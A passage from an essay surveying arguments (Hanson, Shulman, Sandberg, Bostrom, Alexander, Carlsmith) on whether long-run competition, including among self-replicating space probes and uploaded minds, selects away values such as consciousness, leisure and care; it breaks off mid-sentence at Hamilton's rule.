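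The essay argues that nobody needs all these technologies at the outset. A government that can secure its power for ten years might use the time to secure it for another twenty, and then for forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The sequence works only if no rival overtakes the government along the way.

### What checking would have to cost

Finnveden and colleagues' strongest case assumes an institution that already dominates the world. They point out that it would not need to be competitive and could use very inefficient methods of checking, because it could prevent anyone else from building unchecked systems. Premise 1 doesn't hold under such an institution, so its stability doesn't show that careful agents could keep up with rivals who are free to be careless.

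They also suggest that values might stabilise without such an institution if technology had matured, humans no longer died of old age, people could cheaply and reliably give AI systems any goal, and systems with different goals competed equally well. Those who expect competition to continue doubt that giving systems a chosen goal will be cheap enough.

The more often a lineage redesigns itself, the smaller the share of its resources it can use each time to check its successors' values without falling far behind, because the losses compound. If a lineage uses 5% of its resources on checks at each redesign, then after 20 redesigns it is 36% as large as an equally able rival that started at the same size and doesn't check. After 1,000 redesigns, its relative size is close to zero. As a rule of thumb, checking changes the outcome when the share of resources it uses per redesign, multiplied by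 the number of redesigns, approaches 100%.

Backup copies of an agent's values are unlikely to need much storage. If the values and the minds that interpret them make up a millionth of the agent's data, keeping 25 copies of them increases its total storage by only 0.0024%. Having to protect all of its data this way would be a severe handicap, but most files can contain errors without changing what the agent wants.

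Inspecting a new kind of mind could be far more expensive. Using numbers they admit are invented, Finnveden and colleagues estimate that a human-level AI could analyse all of its own parameters for roughly 1% to 100 times the cost of training it. Careful agents would hardly notice the expense at the low end of that range, but they would lose quickly at the high end unless they could spread the cost over very many identical copies.

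The optimistic view is that passing on values reliably takes less effort as technology improves. Once an AI has worked out how to give a successor its own goals, it can reuse the method, and a civilisation with the energy of whole stars could check everything several times. An AI able to design a better mind should also be well placed to examine it. The opposing view is that more advanced minds are harder to check. A superintelligence might need five minutes to verify a mind like a human's, but much longer to verify another superintelligence built on unfamiliar principles. If every advance in design required new methods of checking, the effort might never become negligible.

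Checking that successors share their values should eventually put agents at less of a disadvantage if technology matures, because they can then copy a proven design exactly and no longer need to judge new ones. Careful agents are most at risk before that, while designs are changing quickly and a short delay can mean losing a market or a war. Whether their values survive depends on how many redesigns happen in that period, and nobody knows whether it will be twenty or a million.

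Selection can favour carelessness only if it, too, is heritable, so the same threshold applies to it as to any other trait. If checking leaves careful agents with 1% fewer successors per generation, careless agents have an advantage of about 1%, and carelessness disappears if more than 1% of their successors turn out careful. Careless agents can do little to prevent this because they don't check. Carelessness would persist only if unchecked minds were nearly always careless too. That is possible, because having a value does not by itself imply wanting to keep it, but the argument for continued competition fails if it is false.

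Checking copies for changes in their values may also save some of the resources it uses. Copies that share a goal don't need to guard against one another, and an empire can call on loyal colonies in a war. Without careful checks, random drift might split a civilisation into quarrelling factions that a united rival could conquer. Fidelity would then be an advantage until the next check used more resources than the conflict it prevented would have.

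That point probably comes sooner where there are unclaimed resources. In a settled region with a fixed supply, agents can only replace themselves on average, so they gain little by hurrying. On a new frontier, such as an uninhabited planet or an untried design for a mind, agents that move first can multiply before anyone has checked how they have changed.

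## Selection at the edge of space settlement

An uninhabited galaxy would be a very large frontier of this kind, and the most detailed model of how selection acts on values is set in one. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked how colonists would behave after spreading between the stars for so long that only the fastest lineages remained at the front. He wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, and he used economic theory instead of guessing what those civilisations would want. His model is a version of the five-premise argument in which a lineage's fitness is the speed at which it spreads.

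### Seeds and oases

Hanson treats space as a desert with scattered "oases", such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later turns what it has built into new seeds and launches them further out. Many seeds break down or hit dust on the way. Colonists choose how long to grow, how far and fast to send their seeds, and how "hard" (resistant to damage) to make them. Faster and harder seeds take more resources, so a colony can launch fewer of them.

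A generation lasts T = s + x/v years. The colony grows for s years, and its seeds then cross a distance x at speed v. The average number of seeds per colony that survive the flight is

G = R(s) / (C·A)

Here R(s) is the amount of resources the colony can devote to seeds after s years, C is the amount needed to launch each seed, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive.

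Suppose two lineages send seeds 10 light years at half the speed of light, a flight of 20 years. One grows for 100 years at each oasis and the other for 50, so the first advances 10 light years every 120 years and the second every 70. After a million years, the second is about 60,000 light years ahead, if its smaller colonies still launch enough seeds to replace themselves. A lineage that grew for only ten years would move faster still, but it would die out if fewer than one seed per colony survived on average.

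The frontier therefore moves at the highest speed that a lineage can sustain:

w = max x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

In Hanson's derivation, if colonists at the front could more than replace themselves, some of their descendants could accept slightly slower growth in numbers, launch a little earlier or fly a little further, and pull ahead to become the new front. This can stop only when G has fallen to exactly 1, meaning that on average just one of the seeds launched from a frontier oasis founds a new colony.

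The model assumes that colonists vary in what they want, act independently and share a technology that no longer changes. It also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so each belongs to whoever lands first. Hanson's reason is that police would have to catch the leading seeds, which may travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

### What the frontier uses and what it leaves

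Selection at the edge of settlement very strongly favors seeds that are hardened to survive the journey. If the risk per light year is constant, halving it reduces the number of seeds needed for one survivor to its square root. A colony that would have needed to launch a trillion seeds would then need only a million, and halving the risk again would reduce that to a thousand. The first halving would be worth up to a million times as many resources per seed.

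Far from the origin, the wave of settlement in Hanson's model keeps a steady shape as it moves. Colonists at the frontier there also have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the wave, but they discount anything that would fall behind it. Christiano hoped that selection would favour caring about the distant future, but in this model it favours caring about the frontier's distant future in particular.

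Most lineages eventually fall behind the frontier through bad luck. Hanson assumes that they keep their ancestors' preferences and try to catch up. As more oases fill, they stay longer at each one and accept worse ones. But they won't tolerate very slow growth, and they stop competing for the last oases when the chance of finding one empty is too small. If the best oasis had resources for only 1,000 seeds, even of the kind that takes the fewest resources to make, that chance could not fall below one in 1,000.

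The model predicts that settlers will leave large amounts of resources unused behind the front. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Collecting most of a star's light or extracting its mass may take too long for settlers who are racing to expand. The paper does not estimate what fraction of resources the race would use, and its results are compatible with a very small one, even though the phrase "burning the cosmic commons" suggests that the race destroys nearly everything.

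### When nobody can call the settlers back

Wei Dai questioned the assumption about property rights as soon as the paper appeared, suggesting that colonists could police one another, and could stigmatise and attack the descendants of anyone who broke the rules. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, replied that if colonists already move at the fastest sustainable speed, the resources needed to catch a rule-breaker rise roughly exponentially with the rule-breaker's lead. He added that a rule-breaker who stayed ahead might not care about the stigma. Without property rights, he said, he could predict values from selection alone. If property rights could change behaviour, the outcome would depend on what the colonists wanted, which he did not know how to predict.

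Dai then proposed that groups of related colonists might respect one another's claims and race only along their borders, leaving the interiors of their regions nearly untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out.

Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson considered when coordination stops being possible. While the region around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, later, richer expeditions can overrun anyone who leaves without permission. For example, if settlers leave at 90% of the speed of light and police follow a century later at 99%, the police catch them 1,100 years after the settlers left, about 990 light years away. If technology has stopped improving and both travel at 90%, the police never catch them. Hanson argued that once enough colonists with varied aims are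 moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from the centre no longer work, and competition can no longer be contained.

The 1998 paper finds, in two cases, that colonists shaped by frontier selection should wait to leave home until growth there begins to slow. That is also when home begins to lose its power to stop them, which makes the race harder to prevent. An agreement reached before then could still bind the settlers, but only if they and their successors kept enforcing it themselves.

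Some writers doubt that advanced civilisations would want to spread. Hanson's *Biting Evolution Bullets* quotes Milan Cirkovic's argument that minds without biological bodies would lose the biological drive to fill every niche. Hanson answers that selection needs neither DNA nor violence. A few expansionist lineages would be enough to start a wave of settlement, but only if colonists are as varied as the model assumes. Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions, taken together, will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

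### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In a 2012 reply to Hanson, Carl Shulman compared two neighbouring civilisations that begin settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into great numbers of rich, happy lives. The Locusts have expansion-only values, so they want to spread as fast as possible and have no further use for what they take. If the Locusts were bound to capture almost everything, the Eudaimonians could do little about it. But an even split without waste could be half as good for the Eudaimonians as having the whole universe.

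Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive. They can apply strategy-stealing to space by settling at nearly the maximum speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then starting to build good lives.

He assumes that both sides use self-replicating probes that travel nearly as fast as physics allows. A probe needs star charts, a large library of technical knowledge and an AI to guide it, which together might take up many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to create good lives eventually, or to obey orders that arrive later, might increase the data by one part in a billion. Since data storage would be only a small part of the probe's mass, the instruction might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. In the time the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99.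 Random differences in the distances between stars, or in how many meteorites a probe hits, would matter far more than this gap.

Even a tiny handicap would be decisive if settlement could continue forever, because the faster side would eventually surround the slower one. But the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so probes can only ever reach galaxies within some billions of light years, which helps the slower side. If the two civilisations start 10 light years apart and one is slower by a fraction ε, the slower one arrives first everywhere inside a sphere with a radius of about 10/(2ε) light years. With a handicap of one in a trillion, the radius is 5 trillion light years, far beyond what anyone can reach, so each side gets about half of the accessible universe. With a handicap of one in a billion, the radius is 5 billion light years, and the slower side gets only about 3%. With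 a handicap of 1%, the radius is about 500 light years.

Shulman also expects the temptation to burn resources to fade. Early on, the Eudaimonians would burn them as readily as the Locusts, because each system they sacrificed would help them claim many more. As the accessible universe filled up, speed would gain them less, and they would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached. Locusts left behind the front would keep burning resources. They might dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up, or turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes whose observations could help the front go very slightly faster.

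Hanson agreed in a comment that a group with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of the resources that nobody had burned. The group would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use an oasis for its own ends only once the oasis was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take great foresight and self-control. These traits may be easier to build into a probe than to find in a person, but the probe's descendants must keep them for billions of years. Shulman's reply therefore also depends on near-perfect successor fidelity, which he expects error-correcting codes to provide.

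### Does burning more keep buying speed?

Shulman's figure of one part in a trillion covers only the weight of the instructions. The Eudaimonians would have a much larger handicap if the Locusts could gain speed by burning things the Eudaimonians wanted to keep. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Carlsmith imagines Locusts who burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The Eudaimonians would then have to burn their galaxies too, or keep almost nothing.

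Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, worked out what speed would require. Suppose a civilisation can convert matter entirely into energy. If a fraction f of its launch mass goes into the probes and the rest powers them, their speed is

v = c·√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. A civilisation therefore needs 1/f kilograms of matter for each kilogram of probe. The table applies the formula to a flight across the Milky Way, taken as 100,000 light years, and leaves out braking and damage.

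| Matter used per kilogram of probe | Speed (share of light speed) | Arrival after a light signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 86.6% | 15,500 years |
| 10 kg | 99.5% | 500 years |
| 100 kg | 99.995% | 5 years |
| 1,000 kg | 99.99995% | 18 days |

Each tenfold increase in matter adds less speed than the last, but competitors still have a reason to go faster. If the first to land owns the system, a settler who arrives 18 days after a light signal beats one who arrives five years after it. Sandberg also calculates that for a journey of a billion light years, it is worth waiting a year to gain about one part in a billion in speed.

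Physical limits are more likely to end it. At about 99.7% of the speed of light, collisions with interstellar gas would heat a cube-shaped probe a metre across to the melting point of iron, although a long, thin probe could go faster. Dust grains can also destroy a probe. A probe must also stop at its destination, and if it carries its own fuel for this, even a perfect rocket slowing from 99.5% of the speed of light would need a launch mass 20 times that of its payload. With fusion engines, the ratio would be about 64,000 to one at only 87%, unless the probe had another way to slow down.

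If such limits hold, both sides can reach the top speed. Sandberg concludes that pursuing speed need not waste a significant share of resources. By his figures, the matter in one solar system would be enough to send more than five million kilograms of probes to every star in the reachable universe at about 96% of the speed of light. Even at the most extreme speed he considers, where the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang becomes an obstacle, the launch would use the matter of at most about 100 million solar systems, and there are some 10²² reachable stars.

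The number of stops also matters, because selection needs generations. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light years in one voyage, so lineages must stop and regrow many times. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a scheme in which a civilisation uses a small part of one solar system to launch probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe then copies itself once more to settle the surrounding stars. This takes only two or three generations, so selection has little time to favour Locusts. If probes instead had to stop every million light years, a journey of 10 billion light years would take 10,000 generations, and a 1% advantage would easily be decisive.

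Starting resources may matter more than values in such a race. Sandberg shows that if two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins, because it can send the same probes to the same places faster. A poorer group can still win by being patient if its rival makes a mistake. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The group with the other 20% would take 361 years by the direct route, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby stars.

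Even when every probe travels as fast as possible, a group can still send more of them in the hope that one arrives first or survives where a rival's fails. Sandberg calls such probes "lottery tickets" and accepts that a group could in principle use any amount of resources on them.

A simple game shows how much competition for new galaxies could waste. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second of equal size. Each burns some of its resources and wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to the amount it burns. If both players value the two galaxies equally, each burns half of its holdings, which destroys a quarter of all the resources in the two galaxies. If one player is instead a Locust that wants only the second galaxy, it burns everything it has and wins 71% of that galaxy. The other player does best by burning about 41% of its holdings, which wins it the remaining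 29%.

The waste would be a much smaller share of the total if the prize were much larger. When players compete for 1,000 galaxies, both burn all they own, but that is only 0.1% of the total. This supports Shulman's point that early burning wastes little. The danger is greatest in the middle and late stages of settlement, when the players already hold about as much as remains to be won.

In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, a more recent exchange with people who expect little waste, Dai argues that settlement is closer to a tragedy of the commons than to a contest over a fixed total. Dai adds that resources may be more valuable per unit in larger quantities, because a black hole can absorb waste heat in proportion to the square of its mass. If value followed the same rule, half of the universe's matter would be worth only a quarter as much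 as all of it. An even split would then be much less attractive than Shulman supposed, and fighting for the whole would be more attractive. One reply in the exchange is that negotiation should prevent most of the waste, since few agents are likely to have strongly locust-like values. That is reasonable at the start of settlement, but less reassuring if, as Hanson argues, a long race selects for such values.

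### Defending what has been settled

Shulman's plan also requires the Eudaimonians to keep their systems after they stop racing. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson assumes that they could, because travel between stars takes so much energy that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to conquer it. He makes an exception for long-range weapons, which might destroy a colony with few resources but without capturing anything.

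Sandberg offers a different reason. Defenders who can convert matter into energy can threaten to destroy everything they own before an invader takes it, leaving the invader with a loss. He notes that this may not deter an invader that wants something other than resources. Some Locusts might be like that. A Locust that wanted to spread would gain nothing from a destroyed system, but one that only wanted resources consumed would get what it wanted if the defenders destroyed them. Carrying out the threat would also be painful for Eudaimonians, because they would be destroying the lives they set out to create.

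Carlsmith is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that "space warfare is defense dominant". He does not claim that attackers would win, and says he is no expert in the physics. One commenter on the talk puts the chance that defence wins at about 80%, and therefore expects unrestrained competition with Locusts to lose only about 20% of the future's value. The commenter argues, as Hanson does, that attackers must bring everything they need across enormous distances. This argument may be weaker if the most efficient structures for using a star's energy are huge and unable to dodge. Eudaimonians might then have to live in small, scattered habitats and leave most of the star's energy unused.

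Hanson and Sandberg assume that defence succeeds without calculating what a siege of a developed star system would involve. The 80% is a guess, and Carlsmith's doubt seems justified. Even a moderate threat could cause large losses for Eudaimonians who would rather wait. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources early, instead of in the far future, could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10³⁰. Shulman acknowledges that the need for defence might interfere with plans that last trillions of years, and suggests that the owners could use up their resources quickly instead. That would leave nothing to steal, but it might lose most of what the Eudaimonians had raced for.

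### Latecomers and the interior

The 1998 paper leaves the regions behind the front largely unexplained. Slower colonists might follow the first wave and live on resources it ignored, and Hanson expects their preferences to be quite different. A second wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much volume. When someone pointed out that mutant "squatters" would also appear behind the pioneers, Hanson found this plausible but said he had not modelled it.

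Hanson argues in his 2008 chapter that a lineage can stay competitive at the frontier for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few colonists behind to settle permanently. Selection opposes this only weakly because it takes so few resources. If defending a system also takes few resources, the first permanent settlers keep their systems and send seeds to the abandoned ones nearby. The interior then fills with whatever values those settlers happen to have, which Hanson calls "somewhat arbitrary".

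Suppose two lineages share the front equally, but one leaves permanent settlers at one oasis in 1,000 and the other at one in 10,000. The first would end up with roughly 91% of the region behind the front. Locusts that spend all their resources on expanding would leave no settlers and own none of that region. In this version of the model, selection determines who leads the expansion but has much less influence on who owns the space behind the front, which eventually makes up nearly all of the settled universe.

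The Eudaimonians still have to stay at the front for most of the race. Seven-eighths of a sphere's volume lies in the outer half of its radius, so a lineage that left the front halfway out could settle at most an eighth of the total on its own. If defence takes substantial resources, a later wave of Locusts could take even that eighth.

Hanson also assumes that neighbouring oases gain little by working together. He acknowledges that people far behind recent human frontiers have competed effectively with people at the frontier, and attributes this to economies of scale. If large, long-settled regions had similar advantages in space, they could build better probes or stronger fleets than any frontier colony, and reaching a star first would matter much less.

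## Whether competition removes consciousness, leisure and enjoyment

Locusts want nothing except to spread, but Bostrom argues that much more ordinary competitors could also remove everything people care about from the future, even while civilisation kept growing richer and more complex. He describes one scenario in which nobody is conscious any more, and another in which conscious minds do nothing but work. He doesn't predict either, but he sees no strong reason to rule them out.

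### Minds that outsource and minds that never play

The outsourcing scenario begins with uploads that make many copies of themselves. Engineers learn to separate an upload's mental abilities into modules and to connect them with modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An upload that seldom does its accounts can rent a better arithmetic module by the minute, so it has no reason to keep its own. Later it hires a language module to phrase its thoughts and an executive module to read its goals and manage its affairs. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves, but more efficient rivals gradually displace them, and eventually there may be no complete minds left.

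Bostrom compares the result to companies and states. Most people assume that a company itself feels nothing, and they value it only for what it does for people. If unconscious modules replaced all the people, companies could keep trading and inventing without benefiting anyone. Bostrom calls this "an uninhabited society". He would not object to machines replacing biological humans if the machines were conscious and their welfare mattered.

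The scenario requires that mental abilities be easy to separate. If an arithmetic module worked well only with a language module tailored to it, and both had to fit the executive module, the most efficient unit might be about as large as a human mind. Bostrom accepts that this is possible. But the human design may be best only for brains that cannot exchange parts, and uploads would not have that limit.

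In the other scenario, minds stay whole and conscious but give up humour, games, art, friendship and everything else people enjoy for its own sake. The fittest way to live in this scenario is constant, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom calls agents who keep their consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing, and contrasts them with agents who maximise fitness. Suppose two uploads earn the same income, and one spends a tenth of it on time to play chess while the other spends that tenth on copying itself. The second upload will become more and more numerous, though the chess player may have the better life.

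### Why play and display might stop paying

People danced and told jokes long before they were rich, so modern abundance cannot be the only explanation for these habits. Bostrom explains them as signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can survive with an enormous tail, so peahens can use the tail to judge his health, which they could not easily observe directly. Similarly, a man who dances all night shows that he is strong, and a chief who gives a huge feast shows that he has food to spare.

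Competition might preserve art and play if costly display stays useful, but Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that it will. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. Advanced minds might also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. A bank already judges a loan applicant by their accounts rather than by an expensive watch. In future, an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify that it was honest or clever. An upload that spent 10% of its income on display would lose ground to one that got the same trust from an audit for 0.1%.

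An audit requires an inspector whom both sides trust, so rivals without one may keep using display as a signal. Such display could be beautiful, but it might not be worth having. Bostrom mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people, in which competing chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth.

Some pleasures may never have had an evolutionary use. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, calls the present an "age of spandrels". Spandrels are by-products of evolution that selection did not itself favour. He thinks most music, literature and science are roughly of this kind, because they seldom help the people who like them to leave more descendants. If so, they have lasted because they did little harm to fitness, and stronger competition could remove them even if they became no less useful.

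### When copies multiply faster than wealth

Average income rises only while wealth grows faster than population. Wealth has done so for about two centuries, partly because humans take years to grow up and often want few children. Uploads could multiply much faster.

Suppose each upload in a small population earns $1,000 a year and needs $100 a year to pay for the computer it runs on. Total income doubles every year, but the number of uploads doubles every month. In less than four months, average income falls to $100. The population can then grow only as fast as the economy, and each upload earns little more than its running costs, which is what "subsistence" means here. Bostrom adds that a government which guaranteed every upload an income, without limiting copying, would soon go bankrupt. Settling space would not help for long either. A region expanding at the speed of light contains eight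 times as many resources after twice the time, but a population that keeps doubling at regular intervals eventually outgrows it.

At subsistence, even cheap pleasures affect survival. If an upload earns $102 and needs $100 to run, it can put the remaining $2 towards a copy or spend it on music. If it spent $3 on music, it could not pay for its computer. The uploads that save for copies might increase by 2% a year while the music lovers only maintain their numbers. If the two groups started out the same size, there would be half as many music lovers as savers after 35 years and about a thousandth as many after 350.

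However, selection can happen without poverty. With an income of $1,000, an upload could spend $800 on music and still afford one copy of itself a year, but a rival that skipped the music could afford nine. Music lovers' share of the population would shrink faster than in the poor world, even though they would be thriving. Abundance protects unfit values from extinction, but it protects their share only while most people choose not to spend their wealth on having more descendants.

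Low wages also need not make everyone poor. In *Good News About Subsistence*, the economist Bryan Caplan suggests that parents with few children put the money they save into a trust that owns land and capital, which become more valuable as the population grows. Their descendants would be a shrinking minority but would not die out as long as they replaced themselves. In a separate Econlib post, Caplan reports that he and Hanson nearly agree on the likely outcome, in which a small number of humans live well above subsistence and vast numbers of intelligent machines earn only enough to exist.

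Bostrom doubts that the rich minority could keep its property forever. Even if it could, he would call the outcome a disaster, because the majority would use up resources that could have supported better lives. But he allows that robots without feelings could benefit eudaemonic agents on balance if they made the whole economy larger. Eudaemonic agents could then own more even with a smaller share. For example, one per cent of an economy that has grown a thousandfold is ten times the size of the original economy.

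### The dream time

Hanson thinks humanity is living through a short exception to subsistence. His 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*, published on his blog Overcoming Bias, takes its name from Aboriginal Australian tradition, in which the events of the dreamtime set society's values and laws. He uses the name for an era when people can act on false beliefs and unfit values and still have a large effect on history. Rich people can survive their mistakes. They also spend much of their lives among advertisements, stories and music made by specialists, which their ancestors never needed to defend against.

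Hanson argues that the abundance cannot last, because growth must end. If income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰, but our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Population would then catch up with income, since some groups, such as the Hutterites, already grow much faster than their neighbours. He expects most distant descendants to live near subsistence in scattered societies where little changes, much as hunter-gatherers did.

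The arithmetic on growth is convincing, but it doesn't show that population will fill the available space. Whether it does depends on people being free to have as many descendants as they like, and Hanson makes an exception for "strong central controls". One reader of the essay replied that reproduction would probably be restricted wherever it caused trouble for those in charge, so some regions might be poor and crowded while others were not.

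Hanson also says in the essay that these descendants will be "basically happy", but gives no argument for this claim. Fifteen years later, he wrote on Overcoming Bias that he had not thought enough about how hard and painful a return to stronger selection might be.

### Alexander's Moloch

Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience. Moloch is the god to whom ancient people were said to sacrifice their children in return for victory, and Alexander uses the name for competition that makes everyone give up something they love.

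One of his examples is an island where rats have plenty of food and make art. As they multiply, food runs short. One sect abandons art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. In the end no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

Alexander extends Bostrom's argument by showing that many situations have the same structure, including arms races, sweatshops and fish farms that pollute the lake they share. In each, someone gains an advantage by sacrificing something, and the others must do the same or lose. Once everyone has done so, nobody has an advantage any more, but what they sacrificed is gone. He also explains why the world is not already as bad as this suggests. Spare resources, physical limits, the wishes of customers and voters, and agreements all restrain the process, but he fears that technology will weaken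 each of them. For instance, the owner of a coffee plantation has to treat workers well enough that they don't leave, but will no longer have to once robots can pick coffee for less money.

But his examples mix changes in behaviour with changes in values. A factory owner who wants to pay better wages, but can't because of cheaper rivals, still wants to and could if a law made every factory do the same. In the rat example, the value itself disappears, because the rats who love art die out. Sweatshops and arms races are therefore good evidence that competition can make people act against their values, but much weaker evidence that it replaces those values.

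A reply on the blog Nintil says that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness would win even if they were 95% selfish. A little goodwill might well be enough to keep the fish farmers' lake clean. But it would not save the island rats' art unless the rats also agreed to limit their numbers.

### Hard-working emulations

Hanson made his fullest case for the happiness of poor descendants in *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book about uploads, which he calls "ems". As Alexander explains in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), an employer that needs a thousand programmers could hire one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times. With an unlimited supply of skilled workers, wages fall to the cost of running an em. Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for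 at least 10% overall.

An em at subsistence would not be hungry, ill or cold. It could live in a virtual palace, because the palace would need far less computing than the em. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of about a thousand exceptionally able people who love their work. They would spend at least half their waking hours working. He thinks most would find it good to be an em.

Competition selects for particular values in this world. Many jobs would take a few hours, after which the copy that did the work would end. An em that saw this as death would refuse such jobs, while one that saw it as forgetting an afternoon would accept them and be copied again, so the second attitude would spread whether or not it was correct.

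Employers could also arrange for workers to remember more leisure than they had. Alexander describes an em that goes on holiday every day. Each morning the company makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work in a good mood, but the company gets a thousand days of work for each day of holiday.

Alexander expects competition to go much further, with employers removing ems' sexual desire and drugging them until they think only about the task in front of them. He sees no interesting difference between an economy of such workers and an economy of machines that has no use for people as workers, investors or customers.

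Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. *The Age of Em* cites research suggesting that mental work lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores it by 1% a minute, so people need to rest for roughly a tenth of the working day. Letting their minds wander helps people notice problems they would miss while focused, and love and sex help them form useful relationships. All these traits evolved because they once helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects designers to repair and adapt them before discarding any.

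This is persuasive for the first ems, because nobody would yet know how to redesign them. But a commenter on the post pointed out that one em altered to use 10% less computing power could take over a whole industry. If the saving allowed 11% more copies in each round of copying, altered ems would grow from 1% of the workforce to half in about 44 rounds, or ten months at one round a week. Hanson says the era he describes might last only a year or two in calendar time, and he offers no assurances about what follows. He and Alexander disagree more about how soon competition would have its effects than about what those effects would be.

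### What pure competitors would still need

In his talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith says that people may underrate a world where competition has left only power-seekers. They often imagine a mindless substance that does nothing but copy itself. An audience member suggested that such a substance could be enough, since a superintelligence might release a blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith acknowledged that viruses kill people, but replied that competitors facing intelligent rivals and new problems would eventually need intelligence themselves, because they would have to build spacecraft and understand the world.

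Competition therefore seems fairly likely to preserve knowledge, but it may not preserve curiosity. In his essay on the dream time, Hanson predicts that important discoveries will become very rare once nearly everything worth knowing is known. Competitors would then still need to keep their knowledge, but might gain little from wanting to learn more.

Consciousness is harder to judge. Carlsmith raises the possibility that it comes with any mind that has a working model of itself and the world. If so, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing abilities that competitors need. Bostrom's network of rented modules is a test case for this idea. The network as a whole might keep track of its own state and plans, but so does a company with good accounts, and few people believe that companies are conscious. Selection acts only on what minds do, so whether consciousness survives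 would depend on whether the most efficient design happens to produce it, which nobody knows.

The case for enjoyment is weaker, as Carlsmith admits. Competitors would still have preferences, and pleasure may be closely connected with getting what one wants. But pain can also motivate, and Tomasik suspects that suffering is an important part of learning quickly. As for beauty, Carlsmith grants that a gazelle is beautiful and well adapted, but he doesn't think missiles are very beautiful.

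These doubts rest on a general point about optimisation. Even when two qualities usually go together, selecting strongly for one can yield much less of the other than selecting for that other quality directly. Suppose a thousand possible societies vary in competitiveness and quality of life, where both follow a bell curve and the correlation between them is 0.5. On average, the most competitive society will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for competitiveness, but only 1.6 above the mean for quality of life. The society with the highest quality of life will be about 3.2 above that mean.

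In this example, selection for power still makes life better than average. Life gets worse only when the two qualities draw on the same resources. Resting for up to a tenth of the day makes workers more productive, so competition would preserve that much rest. Any further rest would be pure enjoyment, and a competitor could gain by removing it. So the traits people value might survive in small amounts, up to the point where more of them stops being useful.

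### How good or bad that world would be

Even if we knew which traits would survive, people would disagree about what the resulting lives were worth. They would disagree least about a world without consciousness. Some people admire strength and growth for their own sake, a view that Carlsmith sets aside, but most would agree with Bostrom that wealth is worthless if nobody is there to benefit from it.

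People disagree more about Hanson's ems. Hanson points out that many of the people we most admire are workaholics, including Alexander, who wrote long essays while working full time as a psychiatrist. He asks why similar lives would be worthless in a computer if such lives are good now. This is a fair reply to anyone who values only leisure, but it does not answer Alexander's fear that competition would remove everything from those lives except the work. Hanson's argument also assumes that ems feel as much as humans do. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Caplan complained that Hanson builds the whole book on this assumption without defending it, and Hanson treated the complaint as one about language and emphasis.

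The ems' own opinions would not settle the matter. If employers copy only people who are happy to work and happy to be deleted, nearly all ems will approve of their lives, however those lives compare with others. The daily holiday raises a similar difficulty, because workers at that company remember it as a delightful place even though almost all the time spent there is work.

The number of lives matters too. Suppose the same resources could support either 1,000 rich lives worth 50 units of wellbeing each or 100,000 poor lives worth 1 unit each. Someone who adds up wellbeing would prefer the poor world, because its total is 100,000 units rather than 50,000. If the poor lives were slightly worse than nothing, at −1 each, the same person would think that world a catastrophe. Someone who cares about average wellbeing would prefer the rich world in both cases.

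Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about a fully competitive world much as they feel about wild nature, which some love and others find horrifying. He thinks such a world could be all right, but could plausibly be very bad, so nobody should simply let it happen. Tomasik, who is mainly concerned with suffering, also fears that people in such a world would lose compassion for those who cannot return a favour, such as animals. He would be more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, but not very hopeful, because people who had escaped it might still run detailed simulations of evolution, filled with creatures that suffer as wild animals do now.

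## Whether competition favours cooperation, and whether it has a single outcome

Tomasik fears that competition would remove compassion for those who cannot return a favour, which is the hardest kind of kindness to explain by selection. Help for relatives, regular partners or one's own group is easier to explain, because it can make the helper's traits more common.

### When helping others spreads

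In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a trait for helping relatives spreads. His condition, Hamilton's rule, is

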